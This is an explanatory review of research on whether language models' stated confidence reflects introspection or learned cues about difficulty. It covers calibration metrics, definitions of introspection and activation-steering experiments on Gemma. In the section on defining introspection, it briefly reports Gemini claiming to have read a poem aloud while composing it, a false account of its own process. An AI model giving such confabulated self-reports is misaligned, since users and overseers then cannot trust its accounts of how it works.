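# Where language models' stated confidence comes from: introspection or learned cues about difficulty

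## What a stated confidence is and what it might report

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given a question, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, a sampling program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A user can then ask the model how sure it is of the answer. The model's stated confidence is its reply, such as "85%", "very sure", or just "yes", which it generates token by token in the same way.

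Researchers disagree about what a language model's stated confidence is based on. The model's training text contains a vast number of remarks by people about how sure they are, so it could produce a believable figure that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. But the model also computes probabilities when it produces an answer, and these bear on whether the answer is right, so the figure could report them. The difference matters in practice. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on whether models can monitor their own processing, gives the example of a clinical system that signals doubt when the evidence conflicts or a patient's details are missing, and so sends the case to a clinician. A figure that reflected only how such questions usually turn out could seem accurate on average but fail to flag an unusual patient.

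### Asking the model

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, divide methods of measuring a model's confidence into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit methods ask the model to state its confidence, often as a percentage or a number from 0 to 100. Some prompts offer a menu of phrases instead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, each covering a tenth of the scale, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The prompt repeats the question, the four options and the model's earlier answer, then asks for one of the phrases without reasoning or explanation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used a similar menu with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose parameters are publicly available. Each phrase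 on their menu begins with a different token, so the probabilities for a single token show how likely the model is to choose each phrase. They used the midpoint of the chosen phrase's range as its numerical value.

In the simplest format, the model answers a question, and the researcher then asks it whether that answer is true or false. The researcher takes the probability the model assigns to "true" as its confidence. Steyvers and Peters, who credit this method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), classify it as implicit because the researcher reads the confidence from the model's probabilities rather than its written output. A user who sees only the word "true" learns much less about how confident the model is.

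The evidence a model can use depends on whether it states its confidence before answering (a prospective judgement) or afterwards (a retrospective one). In a retrospective judgement, the model can also use the text of its answer, and it may detect an error in a finished answer more easily than it can predict one. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, chose prospective judgements because they wanted a figure that reflects the model's knowledge of the answer rather than its ability to check one. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) compares two retrospective formats: a one-stage request, where the model gives its prediction and confidence in a single response, and a two-stage request, where it gives its prediction first and its confidence in response to a second prompt.

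The wording of the request also determines what the reply is about. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate uncertainty about their own answers in two ways, as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five classes from "very sure" to "very unsure". They also asked the models to rate how challenging the problem was. Much of the dispute is about whether models' replies reflect the difference between uncertainty about an answer and the difficulty of a problem.

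Whatever the format, stated confidence tends to be coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding by Dai (2026) that more than 78% of replies on a 0–100 scale landed on three round numbers. Recent frontier models can be nearly as coarse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on spotting an author's age from written answers, and DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0 with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Claude Fable 5 averaged 67.7, and its confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. In that dataset, stated confidence was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was correct. Guessing ages from prose is an unusual task, and there is no reason to expect the same correlations on, say, geography questions,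 but confidence that barely varies does little to distinguish one answer from another on any task.

### What to compare the reply with

A stated confidence of 85% means little on its own, so researchers compare it with several other quantities. Explanations of where the confidence comes from differ mostly on which of these quantities it tracks.

The simplest is answer probability, the probability the model gave to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can read it from the probabilities of the option letters. A free-text answer usually has many tokens, so Cacioli averages their log probabilities. He describes the result as a measure of fluency, since it also reflects how the model distributes probability over different wordings. For example, a model may split its probability between "Everest" and "Mount Everest" even when nearly all of it is on that mountain.

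Output entropy takes in the whole spread of probability and not just the winner's share. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is the sum of −p log p over all of them. It is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log(M), when M options share it equally. Yax and colleagues turn this into a score between 0 and 1, which they call output consistency:

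consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

A model might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to the four options of a question. With natural logarithms, the four terms of the entropy are 0.095, 0.150, 0.105 and 0.078, which add up to 0.428. The maximum entropy for four options is log(4), or 1.386. Dividing the entropy by this maximum gives 0.309, and subtracting that from 1 gives a consistency of about 0.69.

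| Probabilities on four options | Entropy H | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

The formula for consistency does not depend on which option is correct. Yax and colleagues define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it puts on the correct option. Accuracy is therefore 0.90 if the correct option is the one with probability 0.90, but only 0.05 if it is one with probability 0.05, in which case the model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten. Consistency is 0.69 in both cases. Even a model that could read its own uncertainty perfectly would get the same reading in both, and would have no basis for stating a lower confidence when it was wrong.

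For a language model, detecting its own uncertainty and judging whether its answer is correct are separate abilities. They often go together, because a model that is good at a subject is mostly consistent on the answers it gets right. They diverge when a model is confidently wrong, and these are the errors users most need warning about. As discussed later with the evidence from training, Yax and colleagues found that when models were trained to predict their accuracy, their predictions tracked the consistency of their answers instead on unfamiliar questions.

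*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes the same problem in terms from decision neuroscience. On a first-order account, confidence is read from the same signal that produced the choice. A model that always outputs its most likely answer would then always be most confident in that answer, and so would have no basis for suspecting an error. On a second-order account, a partly independent process evaluates the answer after it is chosen. Its evaluation can conflict with the choice, which is necessary for a model to catch its own errors.

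Many widely used models do not expose their probabilities, so researchers instead ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. (With the distribution in the worked example, two independent samples would match about 81% of the time.) Because the same answer can be worded in many ways, a common refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Bao and colleagues also rewrite the question in seven ways that keep its meaning, then count the share of answer pairs that agree. In one case, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, correctly solved an equation with complex numbers in its original form, but picked a different option when the options were laid out as a table or the equation was moved to the front. Over the seven versions, it gave the right answer twice, one particular wrong answer three times, and nothing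 usable twice. Only 4 of the 21 pairs matched, so agreement was just 0.19 on a question the model had answered correctly in its original form, the reverse of a confident mistake.

Finally, stated confidence can be compared with the correctness of the answer. Most studies mark an answer right or wrong against a key, but Yax and colleagues use a finer, graded measure of accuracy for multiple-choice questions.

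Difficulty is a different kind of thing from the other items on the list. Unlike confidence, which belongs to one model and its answer, difficulty as Bao and colleagues define it belongs to a question and a population of solvers. They measure it as the share of a reference set of models that get the question wrong. Three quarters of their reference models failed the equation that Qwen3-8B solved. If Qwen3-8B had stated low confidence in its answer, that could have reflected its own uncertainty or the difficulty of the problem, and the number alone would not show which.

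### Calibration and discrimination

One way a stated confidence can be good is calibration, the agreement between the stated figure and the share of answers that are right at that figure. If a model states 75% confidence on a hundred questions and gets 75 right, it is calibrated at that level; if it gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 15 points. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on eighty questions and gets 72 right, then states 60% on twenty and gets 8 right. The gaps are 0 and 20 points, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the error is 4 points.

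Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three right answers, and 0.7 and 0.5 to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average. For Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12.

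A model can be well calibrated without being able to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. Cacioli imagines a Model A that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never changes. His Model B is right 80% of the time, and assigns 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 16 points, but its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Model B is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to double-check.

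Steyvers and Peters point out that AUROC depends partly on how good the model is at the task, so a rise in AUROC may mean better answers rather than better self-monitoring.

A more serious problem for finding out where confidence comes from is that a model can score well on both calibration and AUROC without any access to its own uncertainty. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 geography questions right and 40 of 100 law questions right, and states 90% confidence in every geography answer and 40% in every law answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.77, higher than Gemma's. Yet its stated confidence depends only on the topic, which anyone can see from the question. A test of introspection therefore has to measure something other than calibration and AUROC.

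### What "introspection" has to mean

Two definitions of introspection from 2025 are easier to test in experiments than the dictionary sense, looking into one's own mind. One is much stricter than the other.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the lower standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and that state causes the report. They deliberately don't require consciousness or any specially direct access to the state. Their negative example comes from Google's Gemini, which wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times while composing it. Gemini had no means of reading aloud, and its account copies what human poets say. Their positive example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output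 is. The sampling program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and judged "LOW". At a high setting it wrote about hordes stampeding over flood plains for love, and judged "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence's style, and the model reasoned from that style to its report. Comșa and Shanahan consider this causal chain enough for a minimal case of introspection, though they were illustrating a concept and did not measure how often the model judges correctly.

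Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can now say correctly whether he has a fever, and his body caused the reading, but he has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require that the process be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Philosophers call this privileged access, meaning that a system has information about itself that an observer with the same text lacks.

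Their experiment shows a case where the two definitions lead to different conclusions. They asked four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and requested a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or one in no specified style, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence, even when the real temperature was low, and a low temperature when asked for a factual one. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about an invented creature.

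A second study compared each model's judgement of itself with judgements by other models that saw the prompt and the finished sentence. The model that had written the sentence did no better than the others. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because no model beat chance. Each style of sentence came at both high and low temperatures, so a model judging by style would be wrong about half the time, and any advantage the writing model had would have been hard to detect. The argument therefore rests on the first study.

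The experiment does not show that models lack access to their uncertainty about an answer. Temperature acts on the network's scores after the network has computed them, and it can influence a later report only through the words already sampled. Uncertainty about an answer arises inside the computation, where later steps might in principle draw on it. The experiment is better taken as a methodological warning that a self-report can be plausible and causally connected to the right state while being based on something any observer can see.

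Comșa and Shanahan suggest how a model might report its uncertainty honestly. It could generate several answers out of the user's sight, measure how similar they are, and base its stated confidence on that similarity. This would meet their definition of introspection but not the stricter one from Song and colleagues, because an outsider could sample the same answers from the same model with the same amount of computation. If a model could state its likely consistency without sampling, an outsider would need more computation to match it, and the report would count as introspection under the stricter definition too.

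Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, make a similar distinction without referring to the computation required. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only its input and output texts cannot. Their human example is hunger, which I can recognise in myself without watching my own behaviour but you have to infer from my face or what I tell you. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that a related lightweight account also misses what is essential to introspection. On that account, a system introspects when it represents its own mental states in a form that can guide its behaviour. Her objection is about what counts as genuine introspection, which tests of stated confidence don't need to settle.

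To apply the lower bar to confidence, the researcher has to specify which internal state should cause the stated number, because everything a model writes has internal causes, even a number based only on the question's topic. The candidate is an internal confidence signal, a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers that its layers pass along) that varies with how likely the answer is to be right. The test is to alter the signal and see whether the stated number changes. To meet the higher bar, the model has to predict its own errors better than an outsider that sees the same question and answer. The choice of outsider matters, because a stronger model that knows the right answer will spot the mistakes easily, and its success would prove nothing about what the weaker model can tell about itself.

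### The same dispute about people

Psychologists had this argument about the feeling of knowing before it arose for language models. The feeling of knowing is the sense that an answer is in memory even though the person cannot recall it. In 1965, Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. For each question they could not answer, they said whether they would recognise the answer, and they then took a multiple-choice test. Of these questions, they did better on the ones where they had felt they knew the answer. Hart inferred that people have a monitor with direct access to memory, which can check whether an item is there before they retrieve it.

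In 1992, Reder and Ritter explained the feeling of knowing more simply, arguing that people mistake familiarity with the question for knowledge of the answer. Their subjects practised arithmetic problems, then had under a second to choose whether to recall or work out the answer to each new problem. Some new problems paired familiar numbers with a different operation, so there was no stored answer to recall. The more often people had seen the numbers, the more readily they chose to recall. Koriat's 1997 cue-utilisation account generalised the idea. It holds that people can't directly observe how strong their memories are, so they infer it from cues. Some cues are public, like how hard the material looks or how often one has studied it, and others are private, such as how quickly something comes to mind.

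Private cues like these make it hard to separate introspection neatly from inference. A person who judges by the ease of recall is inferring, but from evidence that no bystander has. Koriat's later work, from 2012, treats confidence as the degree to which the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. Steyvers and Peters compare this work with sampling methods for language models. Agreement of this kind is close to output consistency, and it likewise fails to reveal a firmly held mistake.

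Researchers have adapted this dispute to language models as three views. The first is that models read their own uncertainty, so a stated confidence draws on a signal of how certain the model is of that particular answer, such as the answer's probability or a separate check of how well it fits the question. The second is that models judge by surface cues, so the confidence depends on features any reader can see, such as the topic, the length or a familiar name, and on what training has taught the model to say about similar questions. The third is that models use a general idea of difficulty, so the confidence depends on an internal estimate of how hard the question is, which is broader than any single cue and not necessarily specific to the model answering.

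## The view that models read their own uncertainty

On this view, a stated confidence of 85% reflects something about the model's particular answer. The first-order and second-order accounts introduced earlier are two versions of this view. In the first-order account, the model reads its confidence off the spread of its own answer distribution, while in the second-order account it uses a separate computation to evaluate its finished answer.

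Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, with probability 0.9. On the first-order version, it would state a confidence of about 90%, because nothing in the answer distribution suggests a mistake. On the second-order version, it might state less, if reading "Sydney" as the answer activates knowledge about Canberra that the question alone did not. The two versions also differ in what researchers should find inside the network. If stated confidence is a readout of the answer distribution, altering the activations that produce the answer should also alter the confidence. If it comes from a later evaluation, researchers should be able to change a signal that appears after the answer without changing the answer itself.

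A correlation between confidence and accuracy doesn't show whether a model is reading its own uncertainty or using learned cues about difficulty. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that first-order evidence can produce such a correlation by itself. The topic of the question can too, as in the earlier example of geography and law.

### An early case for self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made the early case for this view in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and most of their tests used models trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

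The researchers first tested the models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest model's probabilities closely matched its success rate across a wide range of subjects, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But a multiple-choice question only requires a model to weigh the options against each other. To test whether the models could judge an option on its own, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Probabilities that are well calibrated when the right answer is listed can therefore be a poor guide to whether it is listed.

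They then had the models judge their own free-text answers, using the true-or-false format described earlier. Without examples in the prompt, the probability the models gave to "true" was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers the models rated above 50% were right far more often than their answers overall.

In one variation, the prompt also listed five answers that the model had sampled for the same question. For a question about the third president of the United States, for example, the prompt would list Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model would then judge whether James Monroe was right. Such a list roughly shows the model's answer distribution. If the model could already read that distribution internally, the list should have made little difference, yet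 it clearly improved the model's judgements on short-answer tasks. That counts against the first-order version, at least for these models, although the list may also have helped by supplying rival answers for comparison.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question, added an extra output to the network, and trained the whole model so that this output matched the share of correct answers. They called this output P(IK), for the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. A version trained only on trivia reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.606 on completing stories and 0.624 on school maths problems. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source document or a useful hint.

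The network produces P(IK) as a separate output, not as part of its text. The researchers also tried training a model to write its confidence as a percentage, but they set the idea aside after seeing no major gains on unfamiliar tasks in early experiments. In a footnote, they warned that the model could be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself. Later work on difficulty takes up the same objection.

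### Whether the number follows the spread of answers

The first-order version is true only if the answer distribution contains information about the individual answer, beyond how hard the question is, and the stated number depends on that information.

There is good evidence for the first of these. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested it with pictures, because an experimenter can set exactly how hard a visual comparison is. In one task, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, compared two patches for contrast. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each of the two possible replies. The difference between the logits, D, determines the probability p of the reply it favours:

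p = 1 / (1 + e^(−|D|))

A logit difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The same picture always produces the same logits, so the researchers made many pictures at each level of difficulty, varying only irrelevant details such as visual noise and small shifts in position. Among equally difficult pictures, Qwen was right more often on those with a larger logit difference. On the contrast task, the logit difference separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for picture difficulty and 0.926 for the two together.

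They also looked for a more distinctive pattern from research on how animals make perceptual decisions. In the standard model, a decision depends on the evidence plus random noise, and confidence depends on how far the total is from the boundary between the two choices. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the evidence for the right answer is weak, say 0.5, the total often falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and these errors are 0.64 from it on average. If the evidence is 3, errors are rare and only 0.28 from the boundary on average. On correct trials, the average distance rises from 1.01 to 3.00. As the task gets easier, confidence should therefore rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones. A signal that followed only the difficulty of the picture would rise for both. Qwen's logit difference showed the predicted pattern on all three perceptual tasks. On more complex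 visual reasoning, it still predicted correctness beyond what difficulty alone could predict, but the full pattern did not appear.

Nobody asked the models in these tests how sure they were, so the results show only that there is a first-order signal to read. Stated confidence matches that signal only weakly. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on multiple-choice questions without letting them reason first. The probabilities the models gave the options separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and the test. Stated confidence scored 0.53 to 0.65 when the models chose from ten phrases, and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave a number from 0 to 100. Rounding accounts for some of the loss. In one extreme case, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 to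 more than 98% of its answers. Still, a model that read its confidence off its option probabilities should have done better.

The gap is wider in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked only for a percentage. It also reports that the entropy of their outputs separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

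A cleaner test would hold the questions fixed and vary only the spread of answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) comes close by repeating the same forecasting questions at different sampling temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement between samples fell from 66% to 30%, and the average number of distinct answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Average stated confidence stayed near 50% up to a temperature of about 1.6, above which the model began to produce malformed replies. Stated confidence therefore doesn't track agreement between the sampled answers. But temperature changes only the sampling, so the model could still have been reading the scores the network computes before temperature is applied. Accuracy also held steady at about 37% over the same range, so it would have been a mistake for stated confidence to change.

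Some evidence for a link to entropy comes from a game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), in which models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. For most models, earlier uncertainty about the answer helped predict the choice even after controls for surface cues, although external cues of difficulty were often more predictive.

Together, these results make the simplest first-order account, in which stated confidence just copies the answer distribution, unlikely. Stated confidence may still draw on that distribution.

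### How Gemma arrives at a rating

The most detailed evidence for the second-order version comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its confidence rating on trivia questions. In each of Gemma's 62 layers, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones.

The order of the prompt therefore matters. The question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break come first, followed by the request for a rating, the ten phrases and "Confidence:". Kumaran and colleagues concentrated on two tokens, the newline straight after the answer and the final colon, where Gemma chooses its phrase. The newline comes before any mention of confidence, so Gemma computes the activations there without having read the request. (The prompt does open with a statement that Gemma will see an answer it gave before, which might hint at a review.)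 Tampering with the newline should change the rating if Gemma has already stored an evaluation there, but not if Gemma works out its confidence only when asked. As a control, the researchers also tampered with the token after the newline.

They started with steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. To find a confidence direction, they averaged the activations over 25 trials on which Gemma had said "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 trials on which it had said "No chance". Gemma's answer was correct in all 50, so the direction could not simply mark correctness. They also checked that the answers contained no hedging words such as "maybe". On 200 other questions, adding the direction at the newline raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to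 35, and steering at the control token had no effect.

Steering can also change an output by pushing activations outside their normal range. At the weaker of the two main strengths, the steered activations stayed within the ordinary variation between trials. At the stronger one, they fell slightly outside it, with a cosine similarity to the originals as low as 0.992, compared with 0.998 or more for 95% of ordinary pairs of trials. Steering moved the control token's activations about as far without affecting the rating, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But steering could still work through a mechanism that Gemma barely uses normally.

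Activation patching tests whether the information already at the newline is enough to drive the rating. The researchers took 200 questions on which Gemma was highly confident and replaced the initial activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. This scrambling lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. At the newline in layer 25, this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the control token. For example, if scrambling had cut Gemma's confidence from 0.85 to 0.05, restoring the newline would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, as expected, since Gemma's output comes directly from there.

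Ablation instead removes information from an otherwise intact run. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This average contains no information about the current answer, so it doesn't encode medium confidence in it. The replacement partly disrupted Gemma's ratings, most of all at layer 25, while the same replacement at the control token had no effect. Gemma therefore uses the newline in normal operation, but doesn't rely on it alone.

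To test whether the newline holds more than a copy of the answer for the final colon to evaluate later, the researchers put the newline's activations from one trial into another, leaving the second trial's question and answer unchanged. If the newline stored only the answer, the swap should disrupt the rating by a similar amount whatever the confidence on the first trial. Instead, activations from low-confidence trials lowered the rating on high-confidence trials, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than the disturbance from swapping between trials with similar confidence, and they peaked at layer 26. The researchers matched the trials for question and answer length, so length does not explain the result.

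Finally, they traced the information's path by blocking attention between chosen tokens, twelve layers at a time. For this they used a shorter prompt that asks for a single digit from 0 to 9 and has few tokens between the newline and the final colon. They counted how often the digit changed over 500 trials.

| Blocked link | Digits changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to control token | about 10% | – |
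| Final colon to question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Final colon to newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer had no more effect than cutting it off from the control token, so Gemma does not seem to evaluate the answer afresh when it gives the rating. Instead, it gathers information from the answer at the newline and uses it at the colon some layers later, which Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval. Cutting the link between the colon and the newline had only a modest effect, however, and nearly four in five rating digits stayed the same.

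With the longer prompt, which has ten phrases, blocking the direct link from the final colon to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information can travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the newline attend to it, 40% still changed. The newline clearly passes on much of the information used for the rating, but other tokens, many of them in the request itself, seem to attend to the answer as well. With this prompt, Gemma may therefore do part of the evaluation after it starts processing the request for a rating.

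The main results also held when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and when it answered maths problems or multiple-choice questions. They held in Qwen 2.5 7B too. In Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering, patching and swapping at the newline worked but ablation did not, because the reasoning also contained information about confidence.

### What the activations add to token probabilities

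The newline could be where Gemma stores a first-order signal, in which case the evaluation would not be separate. Kumaran and colleagues give two arguments against this.

One result concerns the token just before the answer, whose final activations determine the probabilities for the answer's first token. If the rating were a readout of the signal that produced the answer, changing the activations at this token should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on the rating, although the same interventions at the newline changed it on the same trials. This is strong evidence against a direct readout, though it covers only the first token of the answer.

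The other argument depends on how well different quantities predict the rating. The researchers trained linear models, called probes, to predict Gemma's stated confidence from its activations, and trained others to predict it from the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. They report R², the share of the variation in stated confidence that a predictor explains on trials it was not trained on. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect prediction.

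| Predictor of stated confidence | R² | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Six summaries of the answer's token log probabilities | 0.10 | Everything they predict together |
| Newline activations at layer 40, added to the six summaries | 0.38 | The gain over the summaries alone |
| Newline activations alone, in a separate analysis | about 0.75 | Everything they predict |
| Activations just before the answer, in the same separate analysis | about 0.2 | Everything they predict |

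The six summaries are the average, minimum, maximum and variance of the log probabilities, and the log probabilities of the first and last tokens. The 10% is the total for all six, and the 38% is what the newline's activations add to it.

The 0.38 and the 0.75 come from different fits, so the 0.38 can't be read as the part of the 0.75 that token probabilities don't account for. If the activations score 0.75 and the summaries only 0.10, adding the activations should gain at least 0.65. Probes with thousands of inputs need a penalty to stop them from fitting noise. The researchers used a fixed penalty for the 0.38 but tuned the one for the 0.75 on the activations just before the answer, which probably explains most of the difference. On either figure, the newline's activations predict the rating far better than the token probabilities do.

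None of these figures measures how much the newline affects the rating. Probes could also predict the rating from the control token, even though steering and patching had no effect there, so information can be present at a token without Gemma using it from there.

The comparison also omits how Gemma spread its probability over different answers, which is the quantity that matters most to the first-order version. All six summaries describe only the answer Gemma gave. They treat a model that splits its probability between two mountains the same as one that splits it between two names for Everest. Some of the 38% could therefore reflect the spread over different answers. Researchers could test this by adding semantic entropy to the six summaries.

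Kumaran and colleagues describe the signal at the newline as a "richer" evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The signal includes more than token probability, but Gemma's stated confidence is slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.71) than the average log probability of the answer's tokens (0.75).

### Whether the signal is about being right

In the follow-up study with the four models, Kumaran investigated what stated confidence might contain that token probabilities lack, if it isn't information that helps separate right answers from wrong ones. After each model had answered and rated its confidence, a separate prompt asked it whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Kumaran then removed from each rating the part that a linear fit on the option probabilities could predict, and examined the remainder.

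The remainder did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (median AUROC 0.49), but it did predict whether the model would stand by its answer (median 0.64). Conversely, removing from the option probabilities whatever they shared with stated confidence left a remainder that still distinguished right answers from wrong ones (median AUROC 0.69). Further controls for question difficulty and answer correctness led to the same conclusion.

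The activations after the answer also predicted whether the model would stand by it better than they predicted whether it was correct. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on these activations, taken before the model saw the prompt about standing by its answer, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand by its answer, and that token probabilities are the better guide to whether the answer is right.

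These results could also arise if the model estimates whether its answer is right but consistently overrates certain answers, such as those containing famous names. It would rate these answers highly and later keep them, though many would be wrong. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The analysis can't distinguish a tendency to commit to an answer from a consistent error about what is true, because the same model makes both judgements about the same text.

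The finding is also less clear for models that reason before answering. Their ratings again predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than whether it was correct. But in four of seven comparisons, the ratings separated right from wrong answers better than the option probabilities did. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its reasoning, so the probabilities of the final options do not capture it.

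### Whether the signal is private

The experiments on Gemma 3 support the conclusion that a signal predicting the confidence rating forms before the model is asked for the rating, and that changing this signal changes the rating. This meets Comșa and Shanahan's lower standard for introspection to the extent that the signal represents the model's uncertainty. The experiments don't show that the signal contains anything an outside observer could not work out from the question and answer.

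One of the paper's examples is a trivia question about the name for a hare's nest (a "form"). A model could check the answer against a detailed memory of this fact. It could instead register that the question sounds like a common quiz question and that "form" is the kind of word that tends to be the answer, and store that impression at the newline. Steering, patching, ablation and swapping would work in both cases. The steering direction came only from correct answers, but these also vary in how familiar they look. The swaps matched trials for length, but not for familiarity or topic.

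The results count against a simple version of the surface-cue account, in which confidence depends on the question alone. Such a cue would be available as soon as Gemma had read the question, yet the activations just before the answer predict only about a fifth of the variation in the rating, compared with about three quarters at the newline. Most of what the rating depends on seems to require the answer. But the rating could still come from cues in the answer, or in how well the question and answer go together. Scrambling the answer doesn't rule this out, because a scrambled answer is nonsense and should get a low rating whether the model checks its memory or only looks for plausibility. A more informative test would replace a correct answer with a plausible wrong one.

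The signal is also hard to treat as private because Gemma gave its ratings in a fresh prompt, with its earlier answer pasted in as text. Given the same preceding text, a transformer computes the same activations at the newline whoever wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that language models usually have no explicit way to tell whether they wrote a given piece of text. Gemma is therefore evaluating the answer as it would anyone's, without consulting a record of how it produced it. Any advantage it has over an outsider must come from checking the answer with the same stored knowledge it used to produce it. Gaps or errors in that knowledge would then affect both the answer and the check, which is a good reason to expect confident mistakes.

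Researchers would need the comparison with an outsider described earlier to show that the signal is private. They could also test whether the newline's activations still predict the rating after accounting for how familiar, typical and plausible an answer looks. Kumaran and colleagues did neither, since they were studying when Gemma computes its confidence and whether token probabilities explain it. Most of this evidence also comes from one group at Google DeepMind, and the experiments inside the network used open-weight models with at most 31 billion parameters.

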